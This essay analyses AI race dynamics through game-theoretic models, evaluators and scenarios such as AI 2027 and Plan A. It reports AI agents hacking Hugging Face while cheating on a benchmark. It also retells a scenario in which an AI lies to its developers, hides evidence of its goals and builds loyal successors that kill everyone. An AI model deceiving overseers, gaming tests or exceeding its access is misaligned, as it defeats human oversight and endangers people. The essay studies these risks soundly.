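Lag also brings back the prisoner's dilemma. With a hazard of 0.7 and a lag of 0.3, both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each would secretly break away because doing so gives it a higher payoff, 0.411. Joint racing is a Nash equilibrium at every lag.

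It is hard to say whether real lags are long enough to matter. If a discount rate of 3 per time unit represents 30% a year, one unit is ten years. A hazard of 0.9 then means 9% a year, and the longest tolerable lag is about six years. Few developers would keep a model secret for that long. At a hazard of 6% a year, the longest tolerable lag falls to about ten and a half months. Hidden progress is therefore a problem mainly when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

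Even this conversion is doubtful, because it implies that a firm's own progress raises its profits by only about 20% a year, which seems slow for a frontier developer. Faster growth would require a much higher discount rate, because profits in the model grow forever and their total value would otherwise be infinite.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. One way to do this, in their example, is through an outside evaluator embedded in the firm, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. If the evaluator reported what the firm had built, a breach would be visible sooner and less tempting.

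If only one laboratory admits evaluators, its rival learns quickly when that laboratory speeds up. The laboratory still learns about the rival's speed-ups after the usual lag, so the rival is as tempted to break away as before. To reduce the temptation for both firms, each has to be transparent and able to act on what it learns about the other.

Developers have begun to admit evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants them to verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether models and training processes are aligned. That is somewhat different from the role required in the race model, where someone must promptly tell competitors how capable an unreleased system is.

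Anthropic's arrangement with METR could probably be extended to do this. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can publish its own assessments and that Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. OpenAI's first agreements seem further from what the model requires. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says that six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, on whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Those reports would not tell Anthropic whether OpenAI had kept to an agreed pace.

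Reports also take time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, covered the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the four weeks ending on 16 March. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. A report published two months later shortens the lag only for AI systems that would otherwise stay hidden longer. A short, regular statement of each firm's most advanced capability would serve the model's purpose better than a thorough report.

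*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also assumes that firms' disclosures are true. A competitor reading an evaluator's findings would want to know who paid for them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose and will directly fund its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

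*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, is closer to the model in one respect. In one version, a single auditor evaluates several developers' AI models, and all the developers agree to pause if any model fails. Every developer then responds to the auditor's findings, and none has to interpret a rival's private report.

### Hidden models can be dangerous too

In the version with a lag, a model creates no danger until its developer deploys it. But in July 2026, as Tom's Guide recounts, OpenAI's internal agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

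If internal models are dangerous immediately, a firm that races in secret takes on the danger at once but must wait for the extra profit. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, racing in secret from the safety line would then be worth less than pacing, however long the rival took to notice. So the more dangerous unreleased models are, the less a self-interested firm that understands the danger gains by hiding them. This weakens the paper's argument for embedded evaluators, which is that they reassure rivals, but strengthens the more ordinary argument that someone independent should monitor systems that can cause harm before their release.

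### A third developer

The two-firm assumption has some support. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. But METR's report covered four developers, and the signatories of the September 2026 White House accord on AI safety also included SpaceXAI (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Neither group included a Chinese company.

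A third firm that refused to pace would matter even if it started well behind. Suppose two leaders pace at speed 0.5 while a firm 0.3 behind them races. It passes them after 0.6 time units. Until then, the leaders' restraint keeps the frontier safe. Afterwards, the third firm's capability determines the hazard, and the leaders can no longer reduce the danger by going slowly, so they have every reason to race as well. A larger initial lead would make the safe period longer, which may be one reason Amodei combines pacing with limits on China's access to chips.

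### Finding the safety line

To pace development to match safety, firms have to know where safety is. In the model, they always know how far the frontier is from it and how the hazard changes with that distance. The evaluators NPR interviewed are much less confident about measuring either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford said the problem gets worse as evaluations move from single models to systems of many agents.

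A small error in estimating safety can undo much of the benefit. In the version where the hazard is 6.4 times the distance by which development exceeds safety, if both firms overestimate safety by 0.05, they will develop slightly beyond the actual safety level while believing that they are safe. For as long as they continue, they will face a hazard of 0.32, or a 27% chance of disaster in each time unit.

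As in the simpler games, disagreement about the danger can be enough to start a race. A firm that estimates the effective hazard at 0.4, below the lower cutoff, will race whatever its rival promises or threatens.

### Who makes safety advance

The fixed rate of safety progress is probably the most important assumption. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's profits, racing is the only equilibrium if g is below 0.1 and is not an equilibrium if g is above 0.55. Anything that changes g during a slowdown could therefore change which equilibria exist.

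Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If firms that slow down move staff and computing power into safety research, g would rise, and pacing would be easier to sustain than the model implies. The Indian Express quotes him as calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which implies that researchers could make progress on safety without building more capable systems. If researchers instead need to study the failures of the next generation of models, a pause would lower g and might never bring the frontier back to safety.

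Firms would also have to decide who pays for safety research. In the model, safety costs nothing and protects everyone. If one firm's research protected its rival as much as itself, each would prefer the other to do it. This would add a second cooperation problem to the one the paper studies.

### Forgiving a breach

Under a grim trigger, the firms race to disaster after any breach, even if both would rather go back to pacing. They could agree to forgive the breach, but a firm that expects forgiveness has less reason to avoid a breach.

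This is a smaller problem when firms can see each other's progress. Under the Markov pacing profile, the rival races only until it has caught up. Both firms then return to pacing if they have not gone too far past safety. This profile sustains pacing under the same conditions as the grim trigger, so firms that respond quickly don't need to threaten permanent retaliation.

When progress is hidden, the result depends on how far a breach has gone before anyone notices it. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm that races undetected for more than about 0.12 time units gets so far past safety that even level firms willing to forgive the breach would rather keep racing than pause, which leaves little to renegotiate. If the hazard rises gradually from zero, returning to safety stays attractive for much longer. The threat of a permanent race is then less credible, because the firms would still have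 good reason to abandon it.

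## Written scenarios with branching decisions

The models above specify each firm's response to every possible move, but they include only a few firms and a few variables. A written scenario follows one course of events in much more detail, including leaks, elections and government committees, but covers only the responses that occur in its story. Some scenarios branch at a decision and follow each choice to its own ending. Readers can easily attribute the difference between the endings to that choice alone, when other things have also changed.

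### Building a scenario

The best-known scenario of an AI race is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a research group. He and his colleagues started from the present day and wrote one period at a time, the first ending in mid-2025, by asking "what would happen next". When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again.

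*AI 2027* uses forecasts of computing power directly in its story. For example, it puts the training of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ calculations and has its fictional leading company build data centres that can train a model with 10²⁸, or 500 times as many. It also comes with models of when AI would automate research and how fast progress would then become, but these served mostly to check what was already written. Finding or fixing a mistake in one of these models therefore doesn't show whether the story is right.

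Detail makes a scenario easier to criticise, but also less likely to come true as written. A story with 20 steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has a 12% chance of being entirely right. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say their scenario is one of many possible futures. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year, although their median dates were later.

*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, starts from two variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. These lead to five core scenarios with two paths each, which outside experts helped refine. It covers more possibilities than *AI 2027*, but it largely assumes whether there is a race, whereas *AI 2027* tries to explain how one develops.

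### The decision in *AI 2027*

The story's leading company is the fictional OpenBrain. Its American competitors start three to nine months behind, and its main Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, hoping to stay ahead of both the American companies and DeepCent.

In October 2027, OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them about interpretability research, the study of how AI systems work internally. They suspect that it lied because the research could reveal that its goals differ from theirs. The news leaks and causes an outcry. OpenBrain's leaders and senior US defence officials must then choose between continuing at full speed and going back to a less capable model.

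They know that China is only a few months behind and that they would lose a lot of power by slowing down. Their evidence of misalignment is frightening but speculative. The Chinese government can read about the leak, but would struggle to check whether OpenBrain had really gone back to a weaker internal model. The AI has information the others lack, because it is already planning to make its successors serve its own goals. The earlier models treated disaster as random, but here the source of the danger is a player that can hide evidence from people who would stop it.

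The decision is hard because slowing down is safe only if OpenBrain stays ahead. Suppose the officials score a good outcome as 1 and a catastrophe as 0, and think that continuing carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. Continuing is then worth 0.6. Suppose also that slowing down is worth 0.9 if OpenBrain keeps its lead and 0.3 if China overtakes it. The officials should then slow down if they think OpenBrain has a better than even chance of keeping its lead. That chance depends on how China responds and what the US government can do about it.

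### More than one thing changes

In the race ending, the AI builds successors loyal to itself, which eventually kill everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain returns to models whose reasoning people can follow and builds a superintelligence that obeys the small group of people who control it, giving them enormous power.

The endings differ in more than the original choice. In the slowdown, the US government also gives OpenBrain most of the trailing American companies' computing power, protecting its lead. OpenBrain's researchers then solve the alignment problem within months, which no one can choose because it depends on how hard the problem is. *AI 2027* describes the slowdown as muddling through with some luck, and does not recommend many of its choices.

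Each branch of a scenario also has to show a single outcome, even when several are possible. If slowing down would cut the risk of catastrophe from 70% to 40%, a scenario could still truthfully show catastrophe if developers don't slow down and survival if they do. A reader who saw only the endings would think the choice had determined the outcome.

Each side's responses in *AI 2027* do follow from its interests, though the scenario is based on argument rather than a solved game. China keeps racing when OpenBrain slows down, which makes sense for a trailing country that cannot verify the slowdown and expects it to end. In *Racing to Ruin*, a rational rival stops in response to a stop that is visible and permanent, and OpenBrain's slowdown is neither. The choice between the endings has less support. If officials could protect the lead in the slowdown ending by taking over other companies'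 computers, they could have done the same in the race ending. Something else must explain why they did so in only one ending, such as a different estimate of the danger or different people making the decision.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues do not seem to have thought the endings equally likely. They reached the race ending first, by following events forward, and then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. A year later, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), several of them wrote that they did not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead or to slow down alone, which would make the slowdown close to off-path behaviour.

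### Plan A

*AI 2040* recommends a plan for governments, called Plan A, and compares it with four alternatives, one of which is to stop AI development completely. It predicts what would happen if governments carried out Plan A, but does not predict whether they will.

In the story, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. Companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030 if nobody had intervened. As the Japanese trade site ITmedia recounts in *Avoiding AI-Driven Ruin Requires a US–China Agreement* (2026), development of new models pauses while people continue to use existing ones. Most of the world's countries join a consortium by 2030. For the next five years, the consortium lets AI improve only up to the level of the best human experts, and it keeps that cap until 2040 while researchers learn to make AI reliably honest and to verify that it is. After that, development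 continues to superintelligence.

Even under the cap, AI and robots do about 85% of all work by 2035, and the economy doubles roughly every year. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was for development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Plan A also changes what companies can gain by racing. The forum post *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that, under "total research transparency", anyone can see what any AI researcher sees and run any experiment that a researcher can run. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the rule covers the data centres that train frontier models, while those that serve customers stay private. A company could not gain a lasting lead from a secret method, and could see whether its rivals were cutting corners. For declared projects, the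 deployment lag that Fudenberg and Koh study would fall almost to zero.

### Enforcing the agreement

Compliance depends on controlling the specialised chips that train AI. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, lists the rules. Chip factories, their customers and data centres register with the government and accept inspections. Data centres that train AI publish basic information, such as the size of each training run, and must be able to prove that they are running the code they claim. Eventually, software on the chips lets either the United States or China halt them at any time.

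The agreement goes further with newly built computing power, which the two countries can destroy if the deal breaks down. In the scenario, this is called "mutually assured compute destruction".

A simple example shows why the threat might work. Suppose each country gets a payoff of 3 while the agreement holds. If one breaks away and wins, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If they destroy the new chips, each gets 1. A country that catches its rival breaking away would rather have 1 than 0, so its threat is credible. If the rival expects to be caught with probability c, it gets 4 − 3c on average from breaking away, so it does better by complying when c is above one third.

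Switches built into chips avoid one objection to *Superintelligence Strategy*, that neither country could carry out the necessary attacks without nuclear weapons. But they also make it easier to end the agreement by mistake. In the example, a country should destroy the chips at once if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival is secretly breaking away, so a false alarm could end the agreement even if both countries wanted to keep it.

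The switches also do nothing about chips that inspectors never find. The newsletter post *Executive summary* points out that a longer slowdown gives a covert project more time. If the chance of a successful covert project is 1% a year, it adds up to about 10% between 2029 and 2040, and at 3% a year it adds up to 28%. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reply to a commenter defends the plan by arguing that sudden new designs that work with far less than frontier computing power have been rare. That is reasonable evidence about the past, but such discoveries could become more common under the plan because it makes AI research public and gives many more people capable AI to help them with it.

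Continuing to build chips openly offers some protection against hidden projects. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would be small compared with the declared data centres, whose owners could use AI to respond to it. If countries had dismantled the chip industry instead, the same project might have the most powerful computers in the world. This is a reason to prefer Plan A to a complete stop, provided the declared systems remain under control.

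### Whose reactions are predictions?

Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves "naturally", including by thwarting the United States when they would benefit. This resembles fixing one player's strategy in a game and working out how the others would respond, since the other countries' reactions are supposed to follow from their interests.

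The most important reaction is China's agreement in 2029. Agreeing would be in China's interest if its leaders preferred mutual restraint to racing alone, as in an assurance game, and trusted the verification. If they thought the danger small, they would prefer to race alone, and only enforcement could keep them in the deal. The scenario includes no calculation that settles which of these is true, so its writers have to use their judgement.

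The estimates of the risks that make the plan attractive are also judgements. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control under present race conditions. ITmedia reports that the authors put the probability of human extinction from AI at 10% to 30%. The two estimates are compatible because losing control need not mean extinction and the race may not continue.

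Suppose three companies could go from automated research to superintelligence in 18 months, and a forecaster is comparing two plans for them. The forecaster might put the risk of catastrophe at 75% if the companies go at full speed. Under the other plan, a government caps their progress and allows each step only after a company has made a safety case, a structured argument that the step is safe enough. The forecaster might think this would reduce the risk to 40%. Both numbers are opinions, because there is no record of such projects from which to count disasters.

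The 35 points between them could come from extra time for research, from better checks, or from companies no longer fearing that a rival will overtake them. The two numbers aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which considers risks of 75% and 25% at full speed, uses a formal model to estimate the part due to competition.

The benefit also depends on whether a government acts. If there is a one in ten chance that it imposes the cap, the overall risk falls only from 75% to 71.5%. A prescriptive scenario like Plan A leaves that probability out.

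### Grading the forecast

*AI 2027* made dated predictions, which its authors later compared with events. They estimated that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary reading in July 2026 put it nearer 75%. If the whole scenario stretched in proportion, the October 2027 decision would come in about February 2029 at the slower pace, or August 2028 at the faster one. These dates are only a rough guide, because the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up research.

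Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. In January 2026, Kokotajlo said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to Antena 3's *The End Comes Later* (2026), which cites The Guardian. He and his colleagues then expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. About three months later, the AI Futures Project had shortened its timelines again, and Kokotajlo had moved his own median date for an automated coder earlier than late 2029.

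A score of 65% or 75% is respectable for a forecast of this kind, but it provides almost no evidence about the strategic choices. The race and slowdown endings share the same history until October 2027, so they predicted the data for 2025 equally well. Someone who thought the race ending four times as likely as the slowdown before seeing those data should still think so afterwards, even if the score on pace had been perfect.

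Even if AI advanced at half the predicted speed, a company could still face the same decision a few years later and make it for the reasons in the story. To test the scenario's account of that decision, researchers would need cases where a developer found worrying evidence about its own system while a rival was close behind. The partial pauses of 2026 are closer to this kind of evidence than any benchmark score.

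Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, credits it with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026 and something like the fight over Anthropic's Fable model. A correct political prediction would be more relevant here than one about capabilities, but the scenario only loosely resembles the Fable fight, and Alexander picked out the resemblance after the event.

### Criticisms and replies

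Antena 3 also reports that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, objected more specifically that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to happen, and that real-world inertia would delay complete social change. His objection is mainly about timing, but it would also affect the strategic argument if the delay gave governments time to learn and agree, which is the aim of Plan A.

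Plan A attracted the opposite complaint, that it was too hopeful. Semafor's *View* says it reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed. When Semafor suggested that an optimistic message might persuade more people, Kokotajlo answered that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion. That fairly describes the purpose of a conditional forecast, but it doesn't address how likely the first step is.

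A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post raised a more useful political objection, that the story leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies if voters and Congress come to fear them. A takeover would change who the players are, and a government that owned the leading laboratory might have less interest in letting dozens of companies catch up, which is another part of Plan A.

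Other critics called the chip rules Orwellian. Alexander replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines similarly, by registering and inspecting factories and pharmacies, without creating a police state. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The comparison is a fairly good answer to the worry about paperwork, but it is less reassuring about the switches, since no foreign government can shut down an American pharmacy.

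A co-author of *AI 2040* agrees on its Alignment Forum page that it may be very difficult to make AI good enough at philosophy to be trusted with the later stages of the plan, and wishes they had thought about this more carefully. The plan relies mostly on giving many people years of access to roughly human-level AI and hoping they make progress.

Their broader defence is that most rival proposals have never been examined this way. Larsen (2026) says in *Plan A* that none of the other plans has a public scenario of nearly the same depth, and asks people to write some. Writing out the steps can expose a missing one. But a team that writes a scenario in which its own plan succeeds also chooses the opponents' moves, so a scenario by an independent author who expected China to refuse would be a harder test.

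People disagree about what to do if Plan A probably won't happen. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* describes Alexander's case against urging companies to stop unilaterally and their employees to quit. Alexander thinks this might help bring about a global agreement, but would leave the world worse prepared if the race continued, because the companies and employees who cared most about safety would have left it. Mowshowitz replies that people who quit and raise the alarm do have an effect, and that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

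Part of their disagreement is about how bad the race would be. Suppose a global agreement has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity's chance of survival is 90% with it and 50% without it. A campaign for unilateral stopping that raised the chance of agreement to 15% would do harm overall if it also cut the chance of survival without an agreement below about 48%. If that chance were only 10% to begin with, the campaign could cut it to just over 5% and still be worthwhile.

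## Measuring what competition adds: a calibrated model of three laboratories

The effect of one developer's restraint depends on how much its rivals slow down in response and how much of the danger comes from competition. The economist Li Gan quantifies both in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three laboratories racing to build AI that surpasses human scientists. Gan calibrates the model mainly to other people's judgements, choosing its parameters so that it reproduces them. The results therefore show what those judgements imply and are not measurements of the industry.

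### From computing power to danger

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory splits its computing power between serving customers, capability research (building stronger models) and safety research. This computing power doubles every six months, whatever the laboratory does.

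A laboratory at full speed puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, and takes 18 months to cross the model's capability scale. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed. Stronger AI models also speed up research. With the same computing power, it runs ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, so the second half of the scale takes only about three months.

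A slower laboratory has to do the same research over a longer time. Leave aside the help from stronger models, which depends only on the capability reached. By month T, a laboratory with research share x has then done an amount of research proportional to √x × (2^(T/12) − 1). The 12 is there because growing computing power doubles research speed every 12 months. Setting this amount equal to what a full-speed laboratory does in 18 months gives the arrival date:

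2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

If the research share falls from 50% to 25%, the square root is 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828. The right-hand side is then 3.586, and T is 22.1 months. Halving the share adds only about four months to T because it slows research by 29%, not 50%, and because the laboratory has more computing power in the extra months.

The danger has two sources. State hazard comes from having a powerful model in use, and it builds up with every month at a given level of capability. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability rises and not on how fast. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

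hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

At the full-speed safety share, S grows by 0.086 a month, which halves the hazard at any given capability about every eight months. A laboratory that delays therefore reaches each capability level with more knowledge but spends longer at it. At full speed, one more month of delay removes about 0.11 of cumulative hazard through extra knowledge and adds about 0.03 through extra exposure. Gan calls the net reduction, 0.083 or 8.3%, the value of a month. The total cumulative hazard at full speed is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

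### Why a laboratory undercounts the danger

If the takeoff period passes without a catastrophe, each of the three laboratories keeps a basic value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys everything for all three. Suppose each laboratory expects to be worth 100, and one of them adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe by hurrying. It expects to lose 1, and its two rivals expect to lose 2 between them. Gan calls the rivals' loss the hazard externality, because economists use "externality" for a cost that falls on others.

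Arriving a month sooner is worth 2.75% to a laboratory. Of this, 0.25% comes from getting its money earlier and 2.5% from a better chance at the prize. A laboratory that is a year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

A laboratory that hurries alone adds only a third of the value of a month to the industry's cumulative hazard, because the other two projects go no faster. It therefore keeps speeding up until the value of a month reaches about 8.3%, a third of which is 2.75%. If all three hurry, they add the full value of a month to the hazard, but none gets ahead, so each gains only 0.25%. A rule covering all three would slow them down until the value of a month had fallen to 0.25%.

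### Racing compared with a common rule

Gan's common rule sets the same research share for every laboratory, at the level that maximises their combined payoff. That payoff excludes customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm, so the rule isn't necessarily the best one for society.

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
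| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Computing power grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months of repeated doubling, so even a research share of 0.06% is then more than the laboratory's entire computing power at the start. The result therefore assumes nearly six years of uninterrupted growth in computing power. It also assumes that the laboratories discount the future at only 3% a year. At 9% a year, the same formulas give a common rule that takes 55 months and carries a 12% risk.

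The 12-month limit represents a foreign rival catching up, and may be closer to what a government would accept. The 47% risk in that row is high partly because the model holds safety research at 5%. How laboratories use a delay may matter more than its length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a single laboratory that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the normal research schedule up to a year late. Computing power quadruples in a year, so by then the laboratory needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to keep to that schedule, and can put the rest into safety. This leaves a risk of about 8%, even with safety research less productive than in the main calibration. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

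To see what kind of game the three laboratories face, suppose they can choose only between 50% and 0.06%. Gan's formulas then give one laboratory these payoffs, in multiples of the basic value.

| | Both rivals at 0.06% | Both rivals at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory at 0.06% | 1.59 | 0.34 |
| Laboratory at 50% | 2.24 | 0.48 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which all three laboratories would more than triple their payoffs by slowing down together. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, Gan's laboratories each choose one research share for the whole period, so none can threaten to speed up if another does. Some of the racing in the model therefore comes from this assumption.

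### How much of the gap comes from the contest

Competition and the hazard externality both make racing faster than it would be under the common rule. Gan removes one at a time to separate their effects. To remove competition, Gan awards the prize by lottery, so that speed doesn't affect who wins. To remove the externality, Gan makes each laboratory count all the hazard its own research adds, as if it also bore its rivals' losses.

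| What remains | Value of a month at which laboratories stop speeding up | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither | 0.25% | 0.06% | 5.8% |

The risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of this gap. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

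The order of removal matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory gains 2.75% by arriving a month sooner, and the externality triples the effect of that gain because the laboratory counts only a third of the loss. Removing the contest cuts the gain to 0.25%, while removing the externality cuts the multiplier from three to one. After either change, the product is so small that removing the other cause has little further effect. The 65% figure is the average of two calculations, and no policy would produce it.

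The 91% figure is more useful in practice because it applies to the case where governments or companies weaken the contest but laboratories go on ignoring the danger to their rivals. Partial measures also help in the model. If the prize were worth as much as the basic value instead of three times as much, the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. A windfall clause that gave away two thirds of the prize would have this effect if the laboratories placed no value on the causes it funded. Halving the advantage of arriving early also lowers the risk to 49%.

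The contest matters less if the technology is less dangerous. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% risk at full speed, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap and removing it second closes 20%, an average of 44%. At this lower risk, the value of a month at a 50% research share is only 1.7%. Discounting and the externality account for 0.75% of that, so a much weaker contest is enough to explain the same research share.

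### When one laboratory holds back

Gan also works out what happens if one laboratory commits to a low research share and its two rivals then choose their best responses.

| Restrained laboratory's share | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe | If all three kept to that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In every row, restraint by one laboratory reduces the risk by less than a third as much as the common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from the laboratory's own project becoming safer. In the first row, the risk would have been about 61% if the rivals had stayed at 50%, so their response contributes about 4 of the 18 points. The restrained laboratory finishes about four years after its rivals and has a 1% chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, despite the lower risk of catastrophe.

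Rivals face two opposing incentives. With one competitor out of contention, each of the others has a better chance of winning, and so more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages caution. But they are also in a closer contest with each other, and each month of head start shifts their odds more. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than three times the basic value, and by speeding up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times the basic value, so rivals do not respond to a small slowdown.

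We can't observe this ratio, and Gan assumes its value. The model is therefore little help in predicting whether rivals would follow a modest pause, as they do in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, or take advantage of it.

### More laboratories

With three laboratories, each puts 50% of its computing power into research. With two, the share falls to 11%, the takeoff period lasts 27.7 months and the risk is 53%. With four or five, the research share rises to 95%, the most that a 5% safety share allows, and the risk is 81%. Each extra laboratory adds a rival that might lose the prize to a faster one, and each laboratory bears a smaller part of the total loss from a catastrophe.

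These figures assume that five laboratories working at a given pace create no more danger in total than two. Gan assumes this to isolate the change in incentives. If each laboratory instead adds its own danger, a fourth or fifth can lead the others to do less research, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what they all stand to lose. Total risk still rises with each added laboratory, from one to five, because more projects can go wrong.

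Fewer competitors are better both in Gan's model and in the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Each new laboratory in Gan's model brings its own computing power, whereas the other model divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Gan's result is therefore the better guide to what happens when a new, well-funded company enters, and the other paper's result is the better guide to the effect of breaking up or merging existing companies.

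They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, firms expect to lose but race anyway, for the same reason as the states in Tan's "suicide region".

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes catastrophe more likely depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. With few enough firms, extra resources can leave more room for safety work, so a cap on computing power could make an already concentrated industry more dangerous. Gan's model leaves out this effect because it fixes the safety share in advance. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can improve outcomes in some circumstances.

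Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy a risky technology and find that competition can cause either a race to the bottom or too little entry. Too little entry occurs when firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. A race to the bottom becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. The effect of another competitor may therefore depend on how much the others can learn from its experience. Gan's model leaves out this learning by giving each laboratory a separate path to advanced AI.

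### Publishing findings and auditing safety

If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all three would advance together. Working harder would no longer improve any laboratory's chance of winning, so the contest would disappear. The externality would disappear too, because one laboratory's extra research would add a third as much hazard as a joint speed-up and bring that laboratory's own arrival forward by a third as much. Each laboratory would then weigh danger against speed as it would under the common rule. Gan concludes that the average research share would fall to the same 0.06%.

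Most releases of open models do not meet this condition. A laboratory that publishes after a delay keeps its head start until it publishes, and research kept private restores the incentive to race. Gan points out that published findings also reach foreign rivals. The model counts only disasters such as loss of control, so it also leaves out the harm people might do with the published methods. Plan A's research transparency is similar, but comes with an international agreement that would bind some foreign rivals.

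The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but sets no limit on speed. If audits led every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% while its research share stayed at 50%, Gan's formulas imply that the risk would fall from 75% to about 46%. But safer technology also makes it less dangerous to hurry. The laboratories would therefore raise their research share to 75%, the most that a 25% safety share allows, and the risk would be 54%. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1%.

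The laboratories therefore undo about a quarter of the benefit. A 21-point reduction is still slightly more than one laboratory achieves by almost stopping its research, which makes audits look fairly worthwhile even without a speed limit. But the accord doesn't require a 25% safety share, and the laboratories in the model lose nothing by taking computing power away from customers. The model also leaves out what auditors might do directly, such as finding a dangerous system before anyone uses it.

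### What the calibration assumes

The 18 months and 75% risk in the first row of the main comparison are inputs to the model. Gan takes them from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where they are given "for the sake of example". Gan then assumes that racing laboratories put 50% of their computing power into research, and sets the sensitivity of the contest, meaning how much a head start improves the odds of winning, so that 50% is their equilibrium choice. Discounting and the externality account for 0.75 points of the 8.3% needed, so by construction the contest accounts for the rest.

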